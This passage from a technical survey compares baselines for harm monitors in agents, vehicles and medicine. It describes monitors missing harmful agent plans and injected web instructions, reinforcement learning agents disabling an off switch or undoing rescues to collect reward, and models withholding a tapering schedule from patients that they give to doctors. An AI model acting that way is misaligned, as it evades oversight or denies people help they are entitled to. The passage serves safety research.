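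Aviation rules still required TCAS II when Katz and colleagues wrote in October 2025, although ACAS X had become an accepted international standard. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015) had forecast that more than 30,000 aircraft would eventually carry the airliner version. According to Maggard's FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), US rules allowed that version but European rules did not, and nobody had yet applied to certify equipment under the FAA's standard for it. The International Federation of Airworthiness' *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* describes ACAS X as having since arrived in US airspace, but this doesn't establish how many aircraft carry it.

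### Plans that were harmful from the start

A software agent has no velocity to extrapolate, so a monitor has to predict the consequences of the agent's next step another way. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), built for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface, uses a large language model as the world model. Before each step, this model receives the current screen state, the proposed action, the user's task, written safety policies, the last few steps and the agent's current plan.

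The model then writes two predictions in plain language. The short-term one describes what will change on the screen. The long-term one describes how the action will affect the task, for example by moving it forward or creating an irreversible obstacle. SafePred doesn't simulate every later step, because Chen and colleagues consider long rollouts unreliable when web pages and attackers can change the situation at any time. The model next lists the policies the predicted consequences would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation, proposes another action and revises its plan.

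Looking further ahead matters for actions that seem harmless at first. In one case, an agent setting up a programming project tried to change the computer's main Python version. The change would have made the project run, but it would also have broken other software that depended on the old version, and repairing the damage could have required reinstalling the operating system.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on the benchmarks OS-Harm and WASP. OS-Harm covers both misbehaviour by agents and attacks on them, while WASP covers malicious instructions hidden in web pages. They compared SafePred with no guardrail and with HarmonyGuard, which checks an agent's outputs against policies but doesn't forecast the consequences of those outputs.

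| | No guardrail | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm: complied with policies | 87.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| OS-Harm: completed the task | 22.0% | 24.0% | 35.0% |
| WASP: complied with policies | 54.8% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP: completed the task | 63.1% | 76.2% | 97.6% |

These are large gains, but forecasting may explain only part of them. When the guardrails only had to label individual steps as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe steps, while another guardrail that makes no forecasts wrongly flagged 2.5%. The explanations that SafePred gives the agent after an alarm probably account for much of the rise in completed tasks. On the 44 OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, compliance rose from 93.2% without a guardrail to 100%, a difference of only three tasks. SafePred roughly tripled the average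 running time. All the tests used an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

SafePred checks predictions against policies, so it doesn't calculate a baseline. But one of those policies, which Chen and colleagues call goal alignment, requires each action to be a meaningful step towards the task. For that policy, the task and the plan define what counts as normal. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent isn't malicious and that danger comes from attackers or the agent's own mistakes.

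A monitor that uses the current plan as its baseline will miss a plan that was harmful from the start. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent plans to list the largest files, stop the backup service and delete the backups. At each step, the monitor compares the proposed action with what the plan would have done next. The two are identical, so the monitor measures no difference and raises no alarm, even when the agent deletes the backups.

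A goal-alignment rule could even discourage a safer choice. In a sample output from SafePred, an agent abandons its task after reading a malicious instruction to stop, and the model marks this as a violation of goal alignment. That verdict is right, but if the task itself were harmful, stopping would be the agent's best option, and the same rule would push it to continue. If the task were to delete backups, for example, a separate policy against doing so would catch the problem, but only if someone had written one. SafePred also has the agent consider the policies when it first writes its plan, so such a policy could offer some protection at that stage too.

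Updating the baseline after every step causes a slower version of this problem. Suppose the margin is 10 injuries per 1,000 situations, and a vehicle's driving policy becomes more aggressive each week, adding 8 injuries per 1,000 each time. If the monitor always uses last week's policy as the continuation, it never raises an alarm, even though the rate has risen by 80 after ten weeks. The designer can prevent this by keeping an approved version of the policy as the baseline. For an agent, the monitor should also compare the whole plan with an alternative that doesn't come from the plan, before the agent takes the first step.

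### Patients whose treatment hides their risk

In medicine, the default continuation is usual care, and the forecast often comes from a risk score, such as one that estimates a patient's chance of dying within ten years from their age and test results. Some of the patients in the records will have started treatment during those ten years, which complicates the estimate. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four ways of handling this, each of which estimates a different risk.

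Let *T* be the time until the event, such as death, *V* the time until treatment starts, and *t* the time horizon. The last column of the table gives the estimates for a 50-year-old starting dialysis, from data on 2,045 Dutch patients. The treatment is a kidney transplant and the horizon is ten years.

| Strategy | What it estimates | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | P(T ≤ t): death, with or without a transplant | 43% |
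| Composite | P(min(T, V) ≤ t): death or a transplant, whichever comes first | 95% |
| While untreated | P(T ≤ t and T < V): death before any transplant | 34% |
| Hypothetical | P(T ≤ t) if nobody ever received a transplant | 59–62% |

All four figures can be correct at once. The 43% is the risk under the default continuation, in which doctors keep allocating transplants as they do now. It is the right figure for a patient who wants to know their outlook. A doctor deciding whether this patient needs a transplant should start from the 59–62%, which is the risk without one.

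Confusing these two risks can deprive patients of treatment. QRISK3, a British score for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, was developed using data from people who were not taking statins at the outset. Some started taking them later, and the analysis ignored this. As van Geloven and colleagues point out, the score therefore underestimates the risk for someone who will never take statins. A doctor who reads it as the untreated risk may decide a patient doesn't need statins.

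The error can even reverse how patients rank by risk. Suppose severely ill patients have a 40% risk of death without a drug and a 10% risk with it, and doctors give it to nine in ten of them. Their observed risk is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%. Mildly ill patients never get the drug and have a 15% risk. A score trained on these records ranks the severely ill patients as safer. If a hospital then gives the drug only to patients with a score above 14%, it treats only the mildly ill, and the risk for the severely ill rises from 13% to 40%.

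The 13% was a correct forecast for usual care, and the mistake was to use it as the forecast for withholding the drug. A monitor that compared the correct forecasts, 40% for withholding the drug and 13% for usual care, would raise an alarm, but one that used 13% for both would find no difference and miss the harm.

Many published models could lead to this mistake. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* (Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 33 papers on models that predict how Covid-19 patients will fare. In 21 of them (64%), the researchers recommended the model for treatment decisions without an analysis that suited this purpose. Twelve of the 21 didn't mention later treatment, five mentioned it but didn't account for it, and four counted it as part of the outcome. Another seven papers were unclear about which risk they estimated,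 and only five matched the analysis to the aim. The review covers papers from the first months of the pandemic, when researchers were rushed, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

Prosepe and colleagues warn that a young patient with severe Covid-19 may look low-risk only because similar patients received intensive care. They applied the four strategies to 22,251 Dutch hospital patients, with intensive care as the treatment. For a 75-year-old man with two other medical conditions, the 28-day risk was 33% under the "while untreated" strategy, 39% under "hypothetical", 40% under "ignore treatment" and 46% under "composite".

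The 39% is suspicious, because removing intensive care should raise the risk of death above 40%, not lower it. Prosepe and colleagues blame missing data, mainly on breathing rate and oxygen levels. Doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care, so without those measurements the analysis underestimates how much intensive care helps. The hypothetical strategy estimates the right quantity for treatment decisions, but it needs data on everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The other three strategies don't need all that data, but they are reliable only where doctors treat patients much as they did in the original records.

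A score that changes treatment can break that condition by itself. Van Geloven and colleagues call this the prediction paradox, because doctors act on the predictions and their actions make the predictions wrong. A wrong prediction can also come true. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients in some group would survive with intensive care and 5 would survive without it. A faulty score predicts that 95% will die even with intensive care, so the hospital stops admitting them. Then 95% do die, and the score looks accurate in an audit that compares predictions with deaths.

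A monitor that learns usual care from the new records will then treat refusing intensive care as the default continuation and assign it zero harm. To prevent this, the hospital can estimate the baseline from records that predate the score and log the decisions that the score influenced. Old records become less relevant as treatments improve, so the hospital will eventually need new evidence about how these patients fare when doctors admit them.

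## Comparing with inaction or a safe default action

For a cleaning robot, the default continuation means finishing the room, and inaction means standing still. Inaction is an appealing baseline because it separates what the system does from what would have happened without it. It can also flag the danger of staying on the current course, as the delivery vehicle did.

But "doing nothing" is ambiguous until the designer states when it begins. Much of the work on this question comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding good results. An agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a penalty from the reward:

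reward for the task − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

where β sets how much the penalty matters. A monitor can use the same baseline states. It raises an alarm instead of adjusting a reward, and it counts only changes for the worse, whereas some of these penalties count every change.

### Four versions of doing nothing

Let *s_t* be the state of the world at step *t*, and *s₀* the state when the system started. Let *I(s)* be the state that follows *s* if the system does nothing for one step, and *Iᵏ(s)* the state after *k* such steps.

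| Version | What the monitor compares |
|---|---|
| Starting state | *s_t* with *s₀* |
| Inaction since the start | *s_t* with *Iᵗ(s₀)* |
| Inaction for the last step only | *s_t* with *I(s_{t−1})* |
| Last step, with rollouts | *Iᵏ(s_t)* with *Iᵏ(I(s_{t−1}))*, for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on |

The last version runs two forecasts, one from the state after the action and one from the state that a one-step pause would have produced. The system does nothing further in either. Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average of the forecast states, in which the state *k* steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γᵏ, with γ between 0 and 1. A permanent loss that begins after *k* steps then counts for γᵏ of its full size. With γ = 0.9, a vase that breaks in two steps counts as 0.81 of a vase, and one that breaks in 50 steps counts as 0.005. γ therefore acts as a time horizon, and a monitor with a margin of 0.1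 would miss the second vase.

### Sushi and vases on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues show how these versions fail in two small simulated worlds. In the first, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner, who eats it, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. When the baseline is the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as damage, so an agent trained with this baseline learns to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. A monitor with the same baseline would raise a false alarm whenever someone ate a meal.

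Inaction since the start solves this problem, because the diner would have eaten the sushi without the agent. It creates another problem in the second world, where the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. Since the vase breaks in the baseline, an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent learns to collect its reward and then put the vase back, which is called offsetting. A harm monitor using this baseline would not flag the rescue, because an intact vase is no worse than a broken one. But it would also miss the harm when the agent put the vase back, since the vase would have broken without the agent.

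Using inaction at only the last step as the baseline removes the reason to offset, but it misses delayed harm. Suppose the agent moves a vase from a shelf to the belt. One step later the vase is still intact, so the comparison shows no loss. When the vase later breaks, the comparison still shows no loss, because pausing at the last step would not have saved it. Rollouts catch this harm because the vase breaks in the forecast that follows the action but stays on the shelf in the forecast that follows inaction.

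The next table applies all four versions to a harm monitor that forecasts perfectly and counts each broken or missing object as a loss of one. The last row uses a case discussed below, in which an agent leaves a door open and the wind knocks over a vase indoors.

| Event | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Last step only | Last step, with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diner eats the sushi | **False alarm** | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
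| The agent puts a rescued vase back on the belt | Alarm once it breaks | **Missed** | **Missed** | Alarm at once |
| The agent puts a shelved vase on the belt | Alarm once it breaks | Alarm once it breaks | **Missed** | Alarm at once |
| The agent walks away from a door it opened | Alarm once the vase breaks | Alarm once the vase breaks | **Missed** | **Missed** |

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents using several measures of distance from the baseline, and the results mostly support this reasoning. In the sushi world, two of the three measures led to interference when the baseline was the starting state, and none did with either inaction baseline. In the vase world, five of eight penalties led to offsetting when the baseline was inaction since the start, and a sixth sometimes did. None did when the baseline was inaction since the last step, with rollouts. These worlds have only a few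 dozen squares, and the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, so the results show which mistakes a baseline can cause but not how often they occur in practice.

In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end its run before it reached the goal. With inaction since the start as the baseline, the agent disabled the switch under two of the measures when they counted only losses, but not when they counted every change. An agent that keeps itself running has more options than one that has been switched off, so a measure of lost options registers no loss. A monitor that counts only harm could have the same gap, so its designer should make tampering with the off switch a separate reason for an alarm.

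### Should the system undo its own effects?

The 2018 paper treats offsetting as a fault, but *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that it is often what people want. In its example, an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house.

A monitor that uses the last step with rollouts raises an alarm when the agent opens the door. The operator lets the action through because there is no other way out. The agent then walks off without closing the door. By then, doing nothing would also leave the door open, so the monitor raises no second alarm and the vase breaks. Closing the door is offsetting, because it undoes the agent's earlier action, and here it is the right thing to do.

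*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives a more serious example. A car accelerates along a straight road and then keeps a constant speed unless it acts. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. The car is penalized for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. Once the car is moving, doing nothing would result in hitting the pedestrian, so running the light adds no further penalty.

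The 2020 paper therefore recommends comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start, so that the door is still closed and the car is still stationary. To stop agents from returning rescued vases to the belt, it relies on the designer to give the task reward for every moment the vase is safe, rather than once for picking it up.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to this remedy. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects of the finished task. Second, many tasks have no clear moment of completion. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to resist shutdown. They conclude that nobody has yet found a baseline that allows useful offsetting and prevents harmful offsetting.

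Their first and third objections concern rewards, and a monitor gives none, so only the second applies directly. Unlike a penalty, a monitor can also keep tracking an action after it has been approved. When the operator approves opening the door, the monitor can keep the closed door as its baseline until the errand is over, so that it flags the agent for walking away and leaving the door open. For training, Vika similarly suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a task reward.

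A monitor should not keep the same baseline indefinitely. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, accept offsetting in the short term but warn against undoing changes made long ago, because other people may have made decisions that depend on them. For example, if an agent moved a company's files to a new server last year, moving them back could break what staff have built since. A monitor that still used last year's arrangement as its baseline might treat the move back as a return to normal.

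### When doing nothing causes a crash

All four versions assume that doing nothing is fairly harmless. That is true of a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that the assumption fails for any task that needs continuous control. If an agent driving on a highway does nothing, the car will probably crash. Having the agent do nothing from an earlier point may not help, because an agent that takes over from a human driver begins with the car already moving.

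If the baseline leads to disaster, almost any action looks acceptable by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues noticed this in 2018 with the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A monitor using this baseline would also miss much more serious harm. If doing nothing would kill the driver, a manoeuvre that breaks the driver's leg has a large negative net difference and no counterfactual harm.

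Inaction rollouts can also cause false alarms. As Lindner and colleagues note, a robot that jumps needs to prepare for its landing, but an inaction rollout freezes it in mid-air and predicts a fall, so the monitor would raise an alarm about every jump. They suggest letting the agent's current policy take over after the action instead. This would fix the landing, but if the baseline forecast still assumed inaction, only the action's forecast would include skilled follow-up. The same policy should take over in both forecasts unless the monitor is also meant to judge the difference in follow-up.

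Researchers disagree about what the baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues say it should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because its job is to filter out events that the agent did not cause. Both views are reasonable, since an insurer deciding who caused a loss needs the filter, while an operator who wants to prevent injuries needs the safe policy. If the default is a fatal crash, a monitor that uses it as the baseline would not count a driver's broken leg as harm, which does little to protect the driver. Where inaction is dangerous, the designer should replace it with a safe default.

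### Stopping as the safe state

The usual safe default for ground vehicles and mobile robots is to stop. A stationary machine has no kinetic energy, needs no steering and gives people time to decide what to do next. Braking helps even when it can't prevent a collision, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so slowing from 20 to 10 metres per second removes three quarters of it.

Whether stopping is safe depends on where the vehicle stops. It may stop on a level crossing, in a tunnel with fast traffic behind, or in front of an ambulance. Pulling over first avoids some of these dangers but requires more driving, which has its own risks. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

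A monitor whose safe default was "pull over" would have assigned zero harm to that last manoeuvre, because the action and the baseline were the same. If the default had been "stay where you are", the monitor could have raised an alarm, provided its world model included a person under the car. But a monitor with that default can never flag a stationary taxi for blocking an ambulance. The designer therefore has to specify which default applies in which conditions, such as remaining still after any collision until someone has checked around the vehicle. A separate limit on how long a vehicle may stand in a traffic lane would catch harmful stops that the comparison misses.

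### Training vehicles against a braking policy

Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, used a braking policy as the baseline while training simulated vehicles, to solve a problem with ordinary safety constraints. These constraints penalise every violation, including unavoidable collisions, such as when a vehicle starts too fast and too close to a wall. A common training method keeps raising the penalty until violations stop, so if some can't be avoided, the penalty grows without limit and disrupts learning.

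Their remedy is to penalise the vehicle only for violations that it causes or makes worse. Let *G_π* be the worst violation that follows when the vehicle uses the policy it is learning, and *G_μ* the worst violation when it uses the default policy. Positive values mean that the vehicle has broken a safety limit, for example by leaving the track. Leaving aside a discount for later violations, the two main constraints use these quantities:

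average comparison: E[*G_π*] − max{0, E[*G_μ*]}

counterfactual harm: E[max{0, *G_π* − max{0, *G_μ*}}]

The average comparison must not exceed zero, and the harm must equal zero. The inner "max" prevents needless caution. If braking would leave the vehicle three metres from a wall and the learned policy leaves it one metre away, neither action causes a violation, so the harm is zero.

The two constraints differ when conditions are uncertain. Suppose a road is equally likely to be icy or dry. On ice, the learned policy causes a violation of size 2 and braking causes none. On a dry road, the reverse is true. Both policies have an average violation of 1, so the first constraint is satisfied. The second constraint compares the policies separately on ice and on dry road, which gives a harm of 0.5 × 2 = 1.

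When harm is measured against a default policy, following that policy always counts as zero harm. This is a weakness in a monitor but useful in training, because it guarantees that at least one policy satisfies the constraint, even from a starting state where a bad outcome is unavoidable.

The first study used a rover on a U-shaped track with random road friction. The default policy was to brake as hard as possible and steer towards the centre. The second used a tractor parking a trailer, and the default was to brake hard and hold the wheels at their current angle. During training, the simulator replayed the same random conditions with the default policy for four or five steps, and a learned estimate covered the remaining steps. This added 5% to training time for the rover and 25% for the trailer.

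Vaskov and colleagues tested each trained policy from 20,000 random starting positions. In the table, "stayed safe" covers only the starts from which the default policy would have avoided a violation. The first two rows are earlier methods.

| Constraint used in training | Rover: stayed safe | Rover: caused harm | Trailer: stayed safe | Trailer: caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Behavior Specification | 96% | 6% | 93% | 18% |
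| Instantaneous constraint | 93% | 9% | 90% | 20% |
| Average comparison | 97% | 5% | 92% | 14% |
| Counterfactual harm (size) | 96% | 5% | 94% | 11% |
| Counterfactual harm (probability) | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |

A harm constraint did best in both studies, but limiting the probability of harm worked best for the rover, while limiting its size worked best for the trailer. Vaskov and colleagues explain that avoiding all harm in the parking task often required exactly maximum braking, which the learning method rarely chose. A designer might not know in advance which constraint to use, and choosing the wrong one removes most of the advantage. Both studies also involved a single vehicle with nobody else reacting to it.

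This method trains a driver, but a monitor could use the same calculation. Before each manoeuvre, it would simulate the plan and the braking policy under the same sampled conditions and raise an alarm if the average harm exceeded the margin. It would have to infer conditions such as road friction, which were already known in simulation. It would also miss harm caused by failing to swerve. In both studies, the learned policies stayed safe from some starting positions where braking led to a violation. If a vehicle braked and crashed from one of those positions, the monitor would find no harm, because braking is the baseline.

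### Software agents that save drafts

Software agents can usually stop without crashing, but stopping mid-task may be useless. Chen therefore replaces each action with the least committing one that serves the same intention. For example, "send email" becomes "save draft", "execute trade" becomes a simulated trade, "pay invoice" becomes a payment drafted for approval, and "delete table" becomes a logged proposal to delete it. The contract fixes these pairs in advance to prevent gaming.

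The charge for an action, which Chen calls a toll, is

c(a) = ρ(L_a) − ρ(L_ā)

where *L_a* is the eventual loss if the agent takes the action, *L_ā* is the loss if it takes the safe default, and ρ turns a spread of possible losses into one risk figure. The same continuation policy follows in both cases. For ρ, Chen's main example is the entropic risk measure, which for a single step is

ρ(L) = (1/κ) log E[exp(κL)]

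and gives extra weight to rare, large losses. Suppose that sending an email has a 1% chance of costing $10,000 and that saving a draft costs nothing. The average loss is $100. With losses in thousands of dollars and κ = 0.5, the toll is 2 × log(0.99 + 0.01e⁵) ≈ 1.81, or about $1,810.

The toll for the safe default itself is ρ(L_ā) − ρ(L_ā) = 0, whatever the default leads to. An agent that drafts every payment and never sends one incurs no toll, even if the company's electricity is cut off. A draft is harmless only if somebody reads it, so the continuation policy should reflect how often people check the queue. But the toll for choosing the default remains zero even with a realistic continuation policy, because the policy changes both terms equally.

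Comparing with a safe default can also hide the benefit of an action that reduces risk. Suppose that installing a security patch has a 1% chance of breaking a service, at a cost of $2,000, while leaving it out has a 10% chance of allowing a break-in that costs $50,000. If we use averages for simplicity, the expected losses are $20 and $5,000. If the safe default is to log a proposal that nobody reads, installing the patch has a toll of −$4,980. Chen's system doesn't pay agents for reducing risk, so it raises negative tolls to zero. Installing the patch and ignoring it therefore both have a toll of zero, even though installing it is far better.

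Designers can handle this by listing duties with their deadlines. Until an invoice is due, the draft is a sensible baseline. After that, the baseline should be the completed payment, so that continued inaction counts as a loss. The list covers only the duties that someone thought to include, but payments, patches and renewals are fairly easy to identify.

### Doses and withheld advice

In medicine, inaction usually means no treatment. Its outcome is the untreated risk, which records of usual care can easily understate. Richens and colleagues use this baseline in their model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, which they took from an analysis that pooled randomised trials. The model predicts the reduction in symptoms, *y*, from the daily dose *a* in milligrams:

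y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

Here *f* is a smooth curve, θ₁ and θ₂ vary randomly, and ε is noise.

To find the harm, the model compares the same patient with and without the drug. The noise ε is then the same on both sides and cancels out. What remains is the drug's effect on that patient, which follows a normal distribution with some mean *m* and standard deviation σ. Harm occurs where the effect is negative, so the expected harm is

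σφ(m/σ) − mΦ(−m/σ)

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. This figure falls very quickly as the mean moves away from zero. If *m* is 2σ, the expected harm is about 0.0085σ. If *m* is 3σ, it is about 0.0004σ, less than a twentieth as much.

Near the most effective dose, 19.3 mg a day, the average benefit hardly changes with the dose, but the spread of responses still grows. This helps to explain why giving up 2% of the drug's effect can remove 90% of the expected harm. Giving up 0.2% removes half of the expected harm. With a harm aversion λ of 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg.

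The result is useful for choosing between effective doses, but it has two limits. First, the model measures only symptoms, so side effects such as weight gain don't count as harm. Second, a dose of zero has zero harm by definition. Richens and colleagues avoid recommending no treatment because their objective also includes benefit. A monitor that measured only harm would not flag a doctor's decision to leave a severely ill patient untreated.

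Evidence from medical advice suggests that omissions account for a large part of the harm. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from 100 cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or above counts as harm by omission, and recommending one rated 3 or below counts as harm by commission. An error counts as severe only if all three raters gave the action the most extreme rating.

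Across 20 language models and four clinical tools, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who always recommended doing nothing, and found that this could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system they tested. A monitor that used "no advice" as its baseline would assign zero harm to this adviser. It would also miss most of the severe errors by the real systems, since leaving out a vital test has the same result as giving no advice about it.

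These percentages come from a scoring exercise and don't measure injuries to patients. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the advice only implied it, which probably inflates the share of omissions. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some doctors would add without being told. But the figure for doing nothing depends much less on how the grader reads an answer, because that adviser recommends nothing.

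Safety training may even encourage omissions. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) gave language models pairs of questions about similar clinical problems, one written as a patient and the other as a doctor. In one pair, a patient has ten days of alprazolam left, can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks and knows that stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus refused all five times to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, although it explained the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. When the question came from a psychiatrist, it gave a schedule every time.

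All five models that Gringras could compare withheld more from patients. The average gap was 0.38 points on an omission scale from 0 to 4, or 0.22 with a separate judge model. Claude Opus gave the original scores, and its own gap fell to 0.06 with the separate judge. Gringras wrote the scenarios to make caution conflict with good care, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

Of 551 answers that the first evaluation had marked as harmful omissions, the separate judge scored 477 as harmless. Two doctors who used the judge's rubric agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras attributes the harmless scores to the rubric, which gave a low harm score to any refusal that directed the patient to usable help. A panel that audits a monitor under similar instructions would have the same problem, even with different members. The instructions should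 require reviewers to judge what happens to a patient who receives only the answer being scored.

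## Comparing with the best available course

Unlike a monitor that uses inaction as its baseline, one that uses the best available course can flag a doctor for leaving out a vital test, because ordering the test was an option. Designers use this baseline in two ways. A regret monitor raises an alarm when an action is worse than the best one, so without a margin it flags every imperfect action. A recoverability monitor raises an alarm only when even the best response could no longer avoid harm, so it rarely interrupts, but it misses avoidable harm that happens because nobody takes the best response.

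The two monitors assume different continuation policies. J(s, a) is again the expected loss when the system's usual policy follows action *a* in state *s*. Let J\*(s, a) be the expected loss if the best possible response follows *a*, and J\*(s) the lowest expected loss that any course from *s* can achieve. The alarm rules are

regret: J(s, a) − J\*(s) > m

recoverability: J\*(s, a) > c

where *m* is the margin and *c* is the highest loss the operator will accept.

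Suppose the delivery vehicle from the earlier example proposes to hold its course towards the fallen tree. The earlier table gives this action a regret of 55 injuries per 1,000 situations, so a monitor with a margin of 10 raises an alarm. But the vehicle can choose a new action every tenth of a second. If holding course for that long and then responding perfectly would cause 6 injuries per 1,000 situations, a recoverability monitor with a cap of 50 does not raise an alarm. It does so only when the vehicle is so close to the tree that no manoeuvre can keep injuries down to 50.

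### Why regret monitors raise so many alarms

A margin removes the most trivial alarms, but three other problems remain. The first is that the safest course may be useless. If the monitor counts only injuries, the safest thing a delivery vehicle can do is stay parked, so every delivery has some regret. The designer can restrict the alternatives to courses that finish the job in a reasonable time, or count a failed delivery as part of the loss.

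Forecasting errors also make the best course look better than it is. Suppose the monitor considers 100 ways past an obstacle, each of which would really injure 20 people per 1,000 situations. Its estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the 100 estimates will, on average, be about 2.5 standard deviations too low, at 7.5 injuries. A typical proposal then appears to have a regret of 12.5, so a monitor with a margin of 10 will often raise a false alarm. With 1,000 alternatives, the apparent regret rises to about 16. Running a fresh forecast for the alternative with the lowest estimate before comparing removes most of this bias.

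The third problem is hindsight, which Richens and colleagues also raised against taking the largest harm over all alternatives. To avoid it, a monitor should look for the best rule that uses only information available at the time and treats patients the same way if they look alike.

### The safety value function

A recoverability monitor has to identify the states from which the system can still avoid failure. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method from control engineering. The designer first lists the failure states, such as every position in which a car overlaps an obstacle. A function ℓ(x) then gives the distance from state *x* to the nearest failure state, and is negative if *x* is already a failure state.

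For any plan of steering and braking, the monitor finds the smallest value of ℓ along the predicted path, which is the closest the car comes to failure. It then picks the plan for which this closest approach is as large as possible. The result is the safety value function:

V(x) = max over plans *u* of [ min over times *t* of ℓ(x_u(t)) ]

where x_u(t) is the state at time *t* under plan *u*. If V(x) is zero or more, at least one plan keeps the system out of failure indefinitely. All such states together form the largest safe set. If V(x) is negative, every plan ends in failure.

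A least-restrictive filter uses this function to decide when to take over. While V is positive, the ordinary controller can take any action. When V falls to zero, the filter overrides it with the plan that keeps the system safe. If the ordinary controller keeps steering back towards the boundary, control can switch back and forth rapidly and make the motion jerky. Wang and colleagues describe a gentler filter, based on control barrier functions, which makes the smallest correction that still satisfies a safety condition.

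In theory, such a filter does not reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter as one that changes an action if and only if the action could take the system out of the largest safe set. The paper proves that an agent trained with a perfect filter can eventually perform as well as the best policy that never fails. In its simulated tests, filtered agents committed no violations during training and ended up matching or outperforming unfiltered ones.

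The proof requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero, which is too strict for a public road, where another driver could always swerve. Even the best course past the fallen tree injures 5 people per 1,000 situations, so by this standard the vehicle has no safe state to protect. A designer can assume limits on what other road users will do, or accept a small risk and use the cap *c*, but either way the guarantee depends on how accurate the assumption is.

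### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle a distance *d* away, and full braking slows it by *b* metres per second squared. The best plan is to brake fully at once, which takes v²/(2b) metres. The value function is therefore the gap that would remain:

V(d, v) = d − v²/(2b)

At 20 metres per second with *b* = 8, the car needs 400/16 = 25 metres to stop. When it is 60 metres from the obstacle, V is 35 and the filter does nothing. The filter brakes once V falls to zero at 25 metres, and the car stops just as it reaches the obstacle. A driver who slows at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared starts braking about 67 metres away and never triggers the filter.

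Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 6 metres per second squared, but the model still assumes 8.

| | Brakes as modelled (8 m/s²) | Weaker brakes (6 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance really needed to stop | 25 m | 33.3 m |
| Distance at which the filter brakes | 25 m | 25 m |
| Speed on reaching the obstacle | 0 | 10 m/s |

The car passes the real point of no return at 33.3 metres, while the monitor still calculates a spare gap of 8.3 metres. After one second of braking, the car is 8 metres away and still moving at 14 metres per second. The monitor now calculates V = 8 − 196/16 = −4.25, which correctly indicates that a crash is unavoidable.

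Designing for the weaker brakes would fix this. The filter would act at 33.3 metres, and on a dry road the car would stop with 8.3 metres to spare. The extra caution would interfere little with normal driving, because comfortable braking starts much earlier. It interferes more where normal operation takes the system close to the boundary, as when an aircraft lands.

Even with an exact model, a filter that waits for V = 0 can act too late, because a computer updates its controls in steps. The method in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) calculates every state from which the system could cross the boundary before the next update, and triggers the filter there instead. Suppose the car updates ten times a second and could be accelerating at 3 metres per second squared. By the next update it could travel 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 metres per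 second. It would then need 25.8 metres to stop, so the filter must act at 27.8 metres. Borquez's method calculates the margin needed, which engineers often set by trial and error.

A recoverability monitor is much safer when it can perform the recovery itself. One that can only warn the driver needs far more room. If it sounds an alarm at 25 metres and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car hits the obstacle after 1.25 seconds, before the driver has braked. The alarm would have to sound at 55 metres. The "best response" in the calculation should therefore be one that somebody will actually carry out, with realistic delays.

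### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves
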